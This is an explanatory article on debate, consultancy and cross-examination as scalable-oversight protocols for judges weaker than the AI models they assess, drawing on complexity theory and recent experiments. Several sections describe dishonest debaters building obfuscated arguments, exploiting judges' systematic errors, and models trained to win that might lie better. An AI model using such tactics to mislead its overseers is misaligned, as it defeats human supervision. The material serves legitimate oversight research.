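# Cross-examination and debate between models as ways of evaluating AI answers

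## Protocols for a judge who cannot check the answer

Cross-examination and debate between AI models are ways to evaluate an answer that the *judge*, who may be a person or a model, cannot check alone. Other models question the model that gave the answer, look for faults in the answer, or argue the opposite case. The judge reads what they produce and gives a verdict. Researchers in AI safety developed these methods as part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise systems more able than themselves. They hope that following an argument about an answer takes less ability than working the answer out.

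On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. About 42% of the main results have such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more because of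 problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Even specialists can be unable to follow such a proof. Infobae reports that Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, wrote that a colleague of hers could not understand the paper on a favourite problem. A reader in this position could ask another model to look for errors, but may be no better able to tell whether that model's objections are right.

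Formal checking helps much more, but someone must still judge whether the code states the theorem that people care about. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed this for the new results. For OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In November five physicists accepted another OpenAI result, on the Yang–Mills theory of fundamental forces, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Of the 1,147-page written proof they said "we do not claim to fully understand", as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental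 physics is trustworthy* reports. Judging the proof itself was beyond them, so they checked only that it proved the right theorem. Debate and related methods also aim to replace a question the judge cannot answer with one the judge can, in the many fields that have no equivalent of Lean.

### One faulty program, five arrangements

An invented example shows how the protocols differ. A guesthouse with one room asks a model for a program that lists every booking that overlaps with one that has an earlier arrival date. The model's program sorts the bookings by arrival date and compares each one with the booking directly before it. This works on most lists but fails when a long stay spans two short ones. If the bookings run from the 1st to the 10th, the 2nd to the 3rd, and the 5th to the 6th, the program lists the second booking because it overlaps with the first. But it compares the third booking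 only with the second, finds no overlap, and leaves it out. The judge, who reads code slowly and has not thought of this case, has to decide whether the program is correct.

**Direct answering.** The judge sees the request and the program and decides without help from any other model. The guesthouse judge tries a few ordinary lists, gets the right output each time and accepts the program. Direct answering is the baseline because a protocol that does no better isn't worth the extra effort. Papers use the name slightly differently. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge gets a question and chooses between two possible answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses "Direct QA" for a model that solves the whole task from scratch, and has a separate baseline in which the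 judge, like the guesthouse judge, reads a finished answer that nobody defends or attacks.

**Consultancy.** One model, the consultant, argues to the judge that the program is right, or that it is wrong. The experimenter assigns the side, so the consultant defends the false answer half the time. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge can question the consultant for a fixed number of rounds before deciding. They run every question twice, once with each assignment, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%. The design imitates a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that it also makes consultancy rather easy to beat.

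In *open consultancy*, the model is no longer forced to lie, because it argues for the answer it chose itself. The model that wrote the guesthouse program defends its own work, presumably with a fluent account of why sorting puts clashing bookings side by side. A judge who believes everything now scores exactly as well as the consultant, so if the consultant is right on 90% of questions, the judge scores 90%. A high score may therefore be very weak evidence of the judge's skill.

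In a **written critique**, a second model, the critic, sees the same request and program and writes down what is wrong with the program. The judge reads the program and the critique, then decides. A useful critique would name the three bookings above. The protocol relies on the judge being able to check that case by hand in a minute, even though finding it takes some insight. A critic can also describe a fault that does not exist, and then the judge has to notice that the program handles the supposed counterexample correctly.

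**Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict. Kenton and colleagues use three rounds by default. The debaters write either at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, or in turn, so that the second can answer the speech just made. Each can reason privately before it speaks, but the judge sees only the speeches. In the example, one debater says that sorting brings clashing bookings together, the other presents the three bookings, and the first has to respond. Debate adds this right of reply to a critique. A debater can use it to rebut true objections as well as false ones, so the judge has to tell which rebuttals are sound.

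Debates also differ in who picks the sides. In *open debate*, which Kenton and colleagues introduced, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues use *proposer-critic debate*, in which the proposer writes a solution and argues for it, but the critic is free to agree. If the guesthouse program had been correct, the critic could have said so instead of inventing a bug.

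**Questioning by an examiner.** The examiner questions the model that wrote the program and adapts each question to the previous replies. It might ask whether a booking ever needs comparing with anything except its neighbour in the list. If the model says no, the examiner might ask what the program should print for a long stay that spans two short ones, and then what it does print. If two replies contradict each other, the examiner can tell that at least one is false without knowing which. No model argues for the other side. The verdict can come from the examiner or from a separate judge who reads the exchange. A contradiction does not prove that the program is faulty, because a model can write good code and explain it badly.

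### What the judge lacks

The guesthouse judge has the whole program but cannot understand it. This is a *capability gap*, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able to reason about it. If the guesthouse's supplier kept the code secret and the debaters could quote only a few lines of it, the judge would face an *information gap*, in which the debaters can see a document or data that the judge cannot. The readers of OpenAI's manuscripts face a capability gap, because the proofs are public but access to them does not help the readers much.

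Researchers can easily create an information gap by taking a reading-comprehension test and showing the article to the debaters but not the judge. They can also have the same judge answer on its own, without the article to get a rough floor for its accuracy and with the article to get what is usually a ceiling. Kenton and colleagues used this design in three of their nine tasks, and gave debaters and judges a tool that checks whether a quoted passage occurs in the article. In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions with images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

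A capability gap takes more care to set up, because the judge must be worse than the debaters but not hopeless. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap by having each model solve the tasks alone. In one pairing, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

A protocol that works across an information gap, where the judge lacks facts the debaters have, may still fail across a capability gap, where the judge is less able than they are. A debater that quotes the decisive sentence from a hidden article helps the judge, but that help is closer to retrieval than to explanation. Kenton and colleagues object to relying on hidden articles because they expect the lasting difference between people and very capable AI to include reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. Their objection seems right for the manuscripts, but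 the information gap may be the realistic one for an auditor assessing a system whose records only the developer's models can search.

### Testing on questions with known answers

These protocols are difficult to study because nobody can check the judge's verdict without being able to check the answer. A judge who has just read a debate will normally have an opinion, perhaps a confident one, even if the debate misled them.

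*Sandwiching* is the standard way to test whether a protocol helps judges who cannot check the answer themselves. The experiment uses non-experts, experts, and a model whose ability in the subject lies between theirs. The non-experts work with the model under some protocol, without consulting the experts, and the experimenter then compares the two groups' answers. If the protocol brings the non-experts up to the experts' level, there is some reason to hope that it would also help where no experts exist. Kenton and colleagues trace the proposal to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and its formal statement to Bowman and colleagues in 2022, who tried it with an arrangement much like open consultancy.

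Most studies simplify this by replacing the experts with an existing answer key, and many also replace the non-experts with a weak model, which is cheaper and faster. An answer key can be wrong, in which case correct verdicts are counted as errors. Elasky and colleagues found most of the benchmarks they surveyed either too easy for current models or too noisily labelled, and chose programming problems with test cases and grid puzzles with a single hidden solution. A weak model may fail in ways that a person would not, or resist arguments that would persuade one.

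Questions with answer keys are ones somebody could settle, so applying results from them to questions nobody can settle always requires extrapolation. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their findings carry over to subjects where no program can verify the answer, and Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments at all. Testing on known answers can show that a protocol fails, and how. A good result is weaker evidence that the protocol works, because questions nobody can settle may be hard in some new way.

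### Counting the judge's errors

An experimenter who has the answer key can score the judge's verdicts. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. *False acceptance* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *false rejection* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 80 correct and 20 faulty. The counts in this table are invented.

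| | Correct programs accepted (of 80) | Faulty programs accepted (of 20) | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 78 | 14 | 84% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Judge with a critique | 68 | 4 | 84% | 20% | 15% |
| Judge who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The critique leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, but the judge now catches most bugs instead of missing most of them, and also rejects some sound programs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed bug does. The bottom row is more worrying. A judge who never looks at the program scores 80%, simply because most of the programs are correct.

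For this reason Elasky and colleagues report *macro-F1* instead. F1 for the faulty programs is twice the number caught, divided by the sum of twice the number caught, the number missed and the number of correct programs wrongly rejected. The judge alone catches 6, misses 14 and wrongly rejects 2, which gives 12/28, or 0.43. The same calculation for the correct programs gives 0.91, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.67. The judge with a critique gets 0.78, and the judge who accepts everything drops to 0.44. Accuracy is less misleading in experiments with two assigned sides, because the experimenter can balance right and wrong answers in advance.

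### Scoring models and training them

A judge's verdict can be used for evaluation or training. In evaluation, the models stay fixed, and evaluators use the verdict to decide whether to trust an answer or, over many questions, to measure how good a model is. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training process increases by changing the model. After many rounds, the model tends towards whatever wins the judge's approval, which may be honest, well-explained argument or some habit that the judge happens to like.

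The two kinds of error have different effects in training. Elasky and colleagues point out that false acceptance rewards flawed reasoning, whereas false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. The second claim holds if the rejections are fairly random, but a judge who kept rejecting one style of correct answer would presumably train the model out of that style. A model trained to win might also lie much better than a fixed one. The fixed models that debated in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues had already been through training that rewarded honesty, among other things, and this may have hampered whichever side had to lie.

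Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018, with support from complexity theory. According to Kenton and colleagues, the hope was that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could gain by changing its strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Such a guarantee applies to debaters that have finished training against the judge. Most experiments since 2018 have instead tested fixed models instructed to debate, with a few exceptions such as a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan that trained debaters by reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues argue that it is sensible to find out whether a weak judge can use a debate before training anything on that judge's verdicts. Two years later, Elasky and colleagues evaluated verdicts as reward labels but still left training out of scope.

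## What interactive proofs show a weak judge can verify

When Irving and his colleagues proposed debate in 2018, computer scientists had already spent three decades working out how a weak computer can check the claims of a strong, untrusted one. Their basic model is the *interactive proof*, in which a *prover* with unlimited computing power claims that something is true. A *verifier* with little computing time, which can make random choices, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier corresponds to the judge in a debate.

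In a well-known example, the verifier is colour-blind, and the prover claims that two balls that look identical to the verifier are different colours. The verifier puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. So after 20 correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the balls are different colours, even though she cannot see the difference.

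An interactive proof must be *complete*, meaning that the verifier always or nearly always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and *sound*, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. For example, the verifier in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/4, even if the prover is a quantum computer. A verifier can reduce that probability to less than one in a thousand by running the protocol five times and accepting only if every run succeeds.

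### From P to NEXP

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the length of the question, *n*. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list of bookings is in P. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for what a limited judge can work out alone.

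NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, a working timetable proves that a school can fit its exams into ten sessions without any pupil having two at once.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win at Go, on a board of any size, if the rules limit the number of moves. A computer can try every line of play in turn, erasing each one before starting the next. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long, with something like 2^n symbols, and checking it may take exponential time.

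Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than NP. Nearly all specialists believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. In the version of the result stated in Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability 1 and a false one with probability at most 1/2. Nothing outside PSPACE has such a proof, so IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. In principle, a verifier who cannot search every line of play in a game of Go can still use a prover who may be lying to find out who wins.

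### Why an opponent adds power

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied ideas from interactive proofs to human judges. They modeled the judge as a polynomial-time procedure H, which reads a question q and whatever the debaters have said and returns true or false. They then worked out which problems the judge gets right as the number of speeches grows, if both debaters play optimally.

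| What the judge gets | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) is true | P |
| One argument, x | There is an x such that H(q, x) is true | NP |
| An argument x and an objection y | There is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) is true | Σ₂P, the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| Arguments and objections in turn, up to a polynomial number | There is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … | PSPACE |

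The guesthouse program shows what the objection adds. Suppose the question is whether some program of at most 20 lines gives the right output for every list of up to 100 bookings. One model can show the judge a program, but there are far too many possible lists for the judge to try them all. A second model wins if it can name a list on which the program fails. The judge runs the program on that list and checks the output. If a correct program exists, the first model can present it and the second cannot win. If none exists, every program fails on some list, and an optimal opponent will name one. Because the opponent does the searching, the judge can learn whether the program works on every list by testing only one.

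Each further speech adds another "there is" or "for every". Go has this structure. Black can force a win if there is a move for Black such that for every reply by White there is a further move for Black, and so on until Black has won. A novice who cannot evaluate any of the moves can still count the score at the end. The general theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if the debaters play optimally for a polynomial number of turns. Drucker credits the equivalence to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Irving and colleagues applied this existing result to the supervision of AI.

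One example is counting primes. In a small version, Alice, the first debater, claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob, her opponent, says the second figure is false. Alice splits it into 1 for 9 to 12 and 2 for 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the 2. She splits that into 1 for 13 and 14 and 1 for 15 and 16, and Bob challenges the claim about 15 and 16. Alice now has to say which of the two is prime. She picks 15, Bob objects, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5.

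Until then the judge only had to check that two numbers added up to a third. If a total is false, at least one of the two halves Alice gives for it must also be false, so she can move the error but cannot get rid of it. Bob needed four challenges for 16 numbers and would need 100 for the numbers up to 2^100.

Completeness and soundness mean something slightly different in a debate than in an interactive proof. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call a debate complete if Alice can win with a true claim, whatever Bob does, and sound if Bob can win against a false claim, whatever Alice does. The judge therefore relies on Bob being an able opponent, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof is protected from a lying prover by her own coin tosses. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) makes this reliance explicit. It assigns a method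 of supervising AI to a complexity class if a judge who knew that the models were playing optimally could trust the answer, even if she may be unable to verify it. If Bob finds no list on which the guesthouse program fails, that is good evidence that the program works only if he would have found such a list had one existed.

A single prover can also reach PSPACE if the judge can flip coins, but Shamir's proof of this turns the whole computation into algebra, which works only if every step has a known formula. There is no such formula for a person's judgement. Theorists instead model the person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Li and colleagues do this, and say that all earlier theoretical work on debate did too. Debate still reaches PSPACE when the computation contains an oracle, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one question and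 put it to the oracle. A single prover cannot, in general, reach PSPACE in this setting, which is probably the best theoretical reason to prefer debate when the judge is a person.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. One commenter on Hubinger's post goes further and objects to treating a person as a polynomial-time procedure. People can solve small NP problems in their heads but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows as questions get longer, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience. The results are still useful for comparing protocols, since they show that adding an opponent lets the same judge settle harder questions.

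### Questioning copies that cannot confer

In an ordinary debate, the judge must be able to read whatever the verdict depends on. If the argument concerns an object too large to write down, the debaters can only refer to it loosely, and a dishonest one can change what the reference means as the debate goes on. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater may question separate copies of its opponent. The copies cannot communicate and do not know what has happened in the debate since they were copied. Barnes and Christiano claimed that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

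Map-colouring shows why it helps. Alice claims that a map with 2^100 countries can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. A short program can check whether any two countries share a border, but the full colouring is far too long for Alice to write down. If Bob asked her for the colour of one country and then of its neighbour, she could just choose a different colour for the second.

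Now Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy sees the other's question, so each answer can depend only on the country named. Alice is in effect committed to a colour for each of the 2^100 countries. If no valid colouring exists, at least two neighbours must have the same colour. Bob is as capable as Alice and can predict her answers, so he asks about that pair, and the judge only has to compare two colours. If the copies answer partly at random, Bob can ask several of them about the same country and show the judge that they disagree.

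Complexity theorists had already found the same effect in proofs with several provers. The verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved around 1990 that a verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP this way. Their result is harder to prove than the map example because the verifier has no Bob to point to the matching pair, so she has to choose her questions at random. She would almost never find a single bad border among so many. The protocol therefore makes the provers encode their proof so that any error shows up in many places.

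### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may have to read an enormous transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge needs to read. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, across the question and transcript, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

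Their main technique is also called cross-examination, although it involves no questions. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one wrong step. The computation is a *circuit*, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is.

Suppose the guesthouse admits a guest if the room is ready and the guest either has paid and shown a passport, or is a regular and has the owner's permission. Today the room is ready, and the guest has paid but has no passport, is a regular, and has permission. The right answer is 1, for "admit", but Alice claims it is 0.

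| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paid AND passport shown | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | regular AND permission | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | gate 1 OR gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | gate 3 AND room ready | 1 | 0 |

Alice's values for gates 3 and 4 are wrong, but they follow from the values she wrote earlier. Only her value for gate 2 breaks that gate's rule, and Bob names that gate. The judge reads five bits: two for the gate's number, since there are four gates, one for Alice's value, and two for the gate's inputs. Both inputs are 1 and Alice wrote 0, so she loses.

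If Alice's final value is false, Bob can always find such a gate by going through her values in order to the first incorrect one. That gate's inputs are all correct, so its value cannot follow from them. If Alice had written 1 at the last gate, she would have conceded Bob's case, and he could have pointed to that gate. If the correct answer had been 0, Alice could have written the true values, and every gate Bob named would have passed the check.

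For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits: log₂(s) for the number of the gate, one for its value and two for its inputs. With 2^20 gates, a little over a million, that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more. The debaters do much more work, because Alice has to write down a million values and Bob has to find the faulty one. The count also excludes the effort of looking up how the named gate is wired, which the theorem assumes everyone knows.

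For circuits with few layers, the judge can read fewer bits by using a method closer to the alternating moves in Go. The debaters start at the final gate and work back to one of the circuit's inputs. When Alice says an AND gate is 0, she must point to one of its inputs that is 0. When Bob says an OR gate is 1, he must point to one of its inputs that is 1. In the guesthouse circuit, Alice could point from gate 4 to gate 3, Bob from gate 3 to gate 2, and Alice from gate 2 to "permission". The judge reads four bits: the three choices and the value of "permission", which is 1, so Bob wins.

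No method can do much better on a long question. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, because a judge who reads fewer could not reach every relevant position. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most three bits if the judge must be wrong no more than a third of the time. This is consistent with an older theorem, which Drucker attributes to Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor, that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge who tosses coins need read only a constant number of bits of the debate. That theorem does not count the bits the judge reads from the question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues do.

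Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can settle a question with the judge reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log n, if and only if the question is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the judge an advice string of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length.

A judge can decide every question in the class by reading only a few bits. The proof starts with an ordinary debate about the question. The judge's procedure for reaching a verdict takes polynomial time, so it fits into a circuit with, say, n^c gates. Instead of the judge running this circuit, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge then reads c × log₂(n) + 3 bits to check that gate.

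For the other direction, suppose a judge reads only a × log₂(n) bits and chooses each position based on the bits already read. Across all the sequences of bits the judge might read, there are at most about n^a positions to look at. The debaters can leave out any round the judge would never look at, so the debate shrinks to polynomial length. A polynomial-size table can list, for each sequence of bits the judge might have read, where to look next or what verdict to give. That table is the advice string, so the question is in PSPACE/poly.

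Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the question is. That is too optimistic, because it ignores the constant that multiplies the logarithm. Log₂ of a million is about 20, but their own formula gives about 43 bits if the judge's circuit has n² gates, where n is the length of the question, and about 63 if it has n³. Both are still tiny amounts, so the general conclusion holds.

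### What the theorems assume

These results depend on optimal play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give their debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate, however long the computation he has to redo. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system can play optimally, and leave open whether nearly optimal debaters would be honest. Real debaters may face an *obfuscated argument*, which contains an error that neither side can feasibly locate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the debaters' computing time as well as the judge's, though Li and colleagues note that its method covers fewer problems.

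The question must also be defined precisely enough that each step is either right or wrong. Even a well-understood physical process may not meet this requirement. Debaters can settle a dispute about a long simulation the same way as the dispute about primes, by halving the stretch of time they disagree about until one step is left. But if every step includes random noise, Alice can choose noise that makes each step look plausible yet leads to a very improbable result. Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but they doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

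Finally, the judge must never make a mistake on the step that decides the debate. Checking an AND gate is easy, but a human judge would face steps written in ordinary language or unfamiliar mathematics. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters end up arguing over whether "the free functor" is unique. The debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique. A judge who knows none of these terms might still see that the conclusion follows, but Irving and colleagues wonder whether people can do this reliably. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. If a judge consistently gets one kind of step wrong, a dishonest Alice can try to make her false step one of that kind.

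## Why the proofs may fail with real models and real judges

Theorists have made more progress extending the proofs to debaters with limited computing time than to judges who make mistakes.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Around 2020 Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew little physics. Their main result, reported in *Debate update*, was that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which neither side could find the error even though both knew the conclusion was false.

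Factoring gives the simplest example. Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors without revealing them, so Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. To identify the false one, Bob would have to work out which range contains the factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for a number this size.

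When Alice miscounted the primes from 1 to 16, Bob could always tell which half of the range she had got wrong, but now he can only guess. If Alice splits each claim he picks into ten subclaims, for six rounds, he has a one in a million chance of ending up at the false one. With q subclaims in each of d rounds, the chance is 1 in q^d.

The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who defends it, another who disputes it, and steps that look fine whenever anyone checks them.

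In the factoring example, Bob can reply that factoring is hard, so his failure to find the error is no evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano accept this and doubt that the example would defeat debate in practice. They worry more about the physics debates, where the false arguments looked like honest ones. They say a debater can build such an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, then arguing that the subclaim is true and implies the answer.

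The recipe works perfectly in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise, the first is. She can split each assertion again in the same way to get four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

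The evidence that this works outside logic is fairly thin. It consists of a few arguments by skilled human debaters, and the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But the honest arguments had their own problems. Some ran to about 30 steps with less than half written out, and the two sides might end up disagreeing only about whether a claim was certain or 96% likely. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

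Barnes and Christiano trace the difficulty to the way experts know things. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because of concepts and instincts developed over many problems. An argument that a layperson can follow step by step is much longer, and the physicist's instincts may not help to find a mistake in it. If models are like this too, debate loses most of its theoretical power. When debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is far below PSPACE. MA is like NP, except that the computer checking the proof can make random choices.

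### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by dropping the round-by-round splitting. Alice writes out her entire argument, down to steps a person can judge, and Bob points to a wrong step, as in the guesthouse circuit. Finding it takes him about as much work as writing the argument took her. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can therefore win, and according to Li and colleagues, a person has to judge only one step. Alice can no longer defend her claim about the 617-digit number, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

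The drawback is that the arguments become very long. An argument that splits into ten parts at each of six levels has a million steps at the bottom, and the debaters have to produce and read them all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to documenting a program so fully that the documentation answers every plausible criticism in advance. Debate was originally attractive because the debaters could go straight to the disputed part of an enormous argument and ignore the rest, which they can't do if they have to read every step.

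### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to keep that advantage. In their protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, Bob only has to give sensible probabilities and no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
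2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
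5. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses by comparison with Bob's probability for it.

Bob always loses what Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose for simplicity that the judge could settle any one of them. Alice has to choose a claim and bet against the 90%. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. She doesn't know which claim is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting the other way also gives an average of zero. Alice can't profit because the obfuscation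 that made Bob helpless in an ordinary debate also hides the false claim from her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar holds for any strategy Alice might use. There is always a Bob whose probabilities are *indistinguishable* from the truth to her, meaning that, on average over the questions, no quick test that uses Alice's abilities can tell the real pattern of true and false subclaims from one drawn at random using Bob's probabilities. If Alice could reliably pick out the subclaims Bob was wrong about, her choices would be such a test. So Bob can keep her winnings from betting as close to zero as he likes by using more computing time. She is left with the small initial reward, which is worth less the more often she gives wrong answers.

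The theorem describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her claims into very few parts at a time to keep the bound small.

A bigger problem is that the theorem proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by starting with uniform guesses, finding a test they fail, correcting them and repeating until no such test exists. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure on a question whose answer they don't know, and training would have to find Bob some other way. Bob also has to respond to Alice's particular strategy, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times after each update to Alice.

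Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both sides, starting with two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model. The questions were about long passages, and stronger models served as the final judge. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing inaccurate ones, among other things. The models settled into degenerate strategies instead of truthful ones. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can learn. They may be right, but the model was tiny by 2026 standards, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable model could learn to play Bob.

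### Arguments in which every step matters

Bob can also use vague doubts against an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct ten-step proof in which every step is necessary. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 90% chance of being right. He has given a true conclusion a probability of zero, but his probability for each step is off by only 0.1. Even though Alice knows that all ten steps are correct, she can't show that Bob has made more than a small mistake about any of them.

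Prover-estimator debate deals with this by rejecting such arguments, whether they are true or false. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if she can split it in a way that is *ρ-stable*. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are coordinated. When ρ is small, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

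Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 published papers on a drug show that it works. If 66 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those must be wrong to overturn it. To deny the claim, Bob has to give at least one paper a probability off by 17/66, or about a quarter, and Alice can bet against that. Here ρ is about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it and ρ is 50. For a proof with q necessary steps, ρ is q, the worst possible value.

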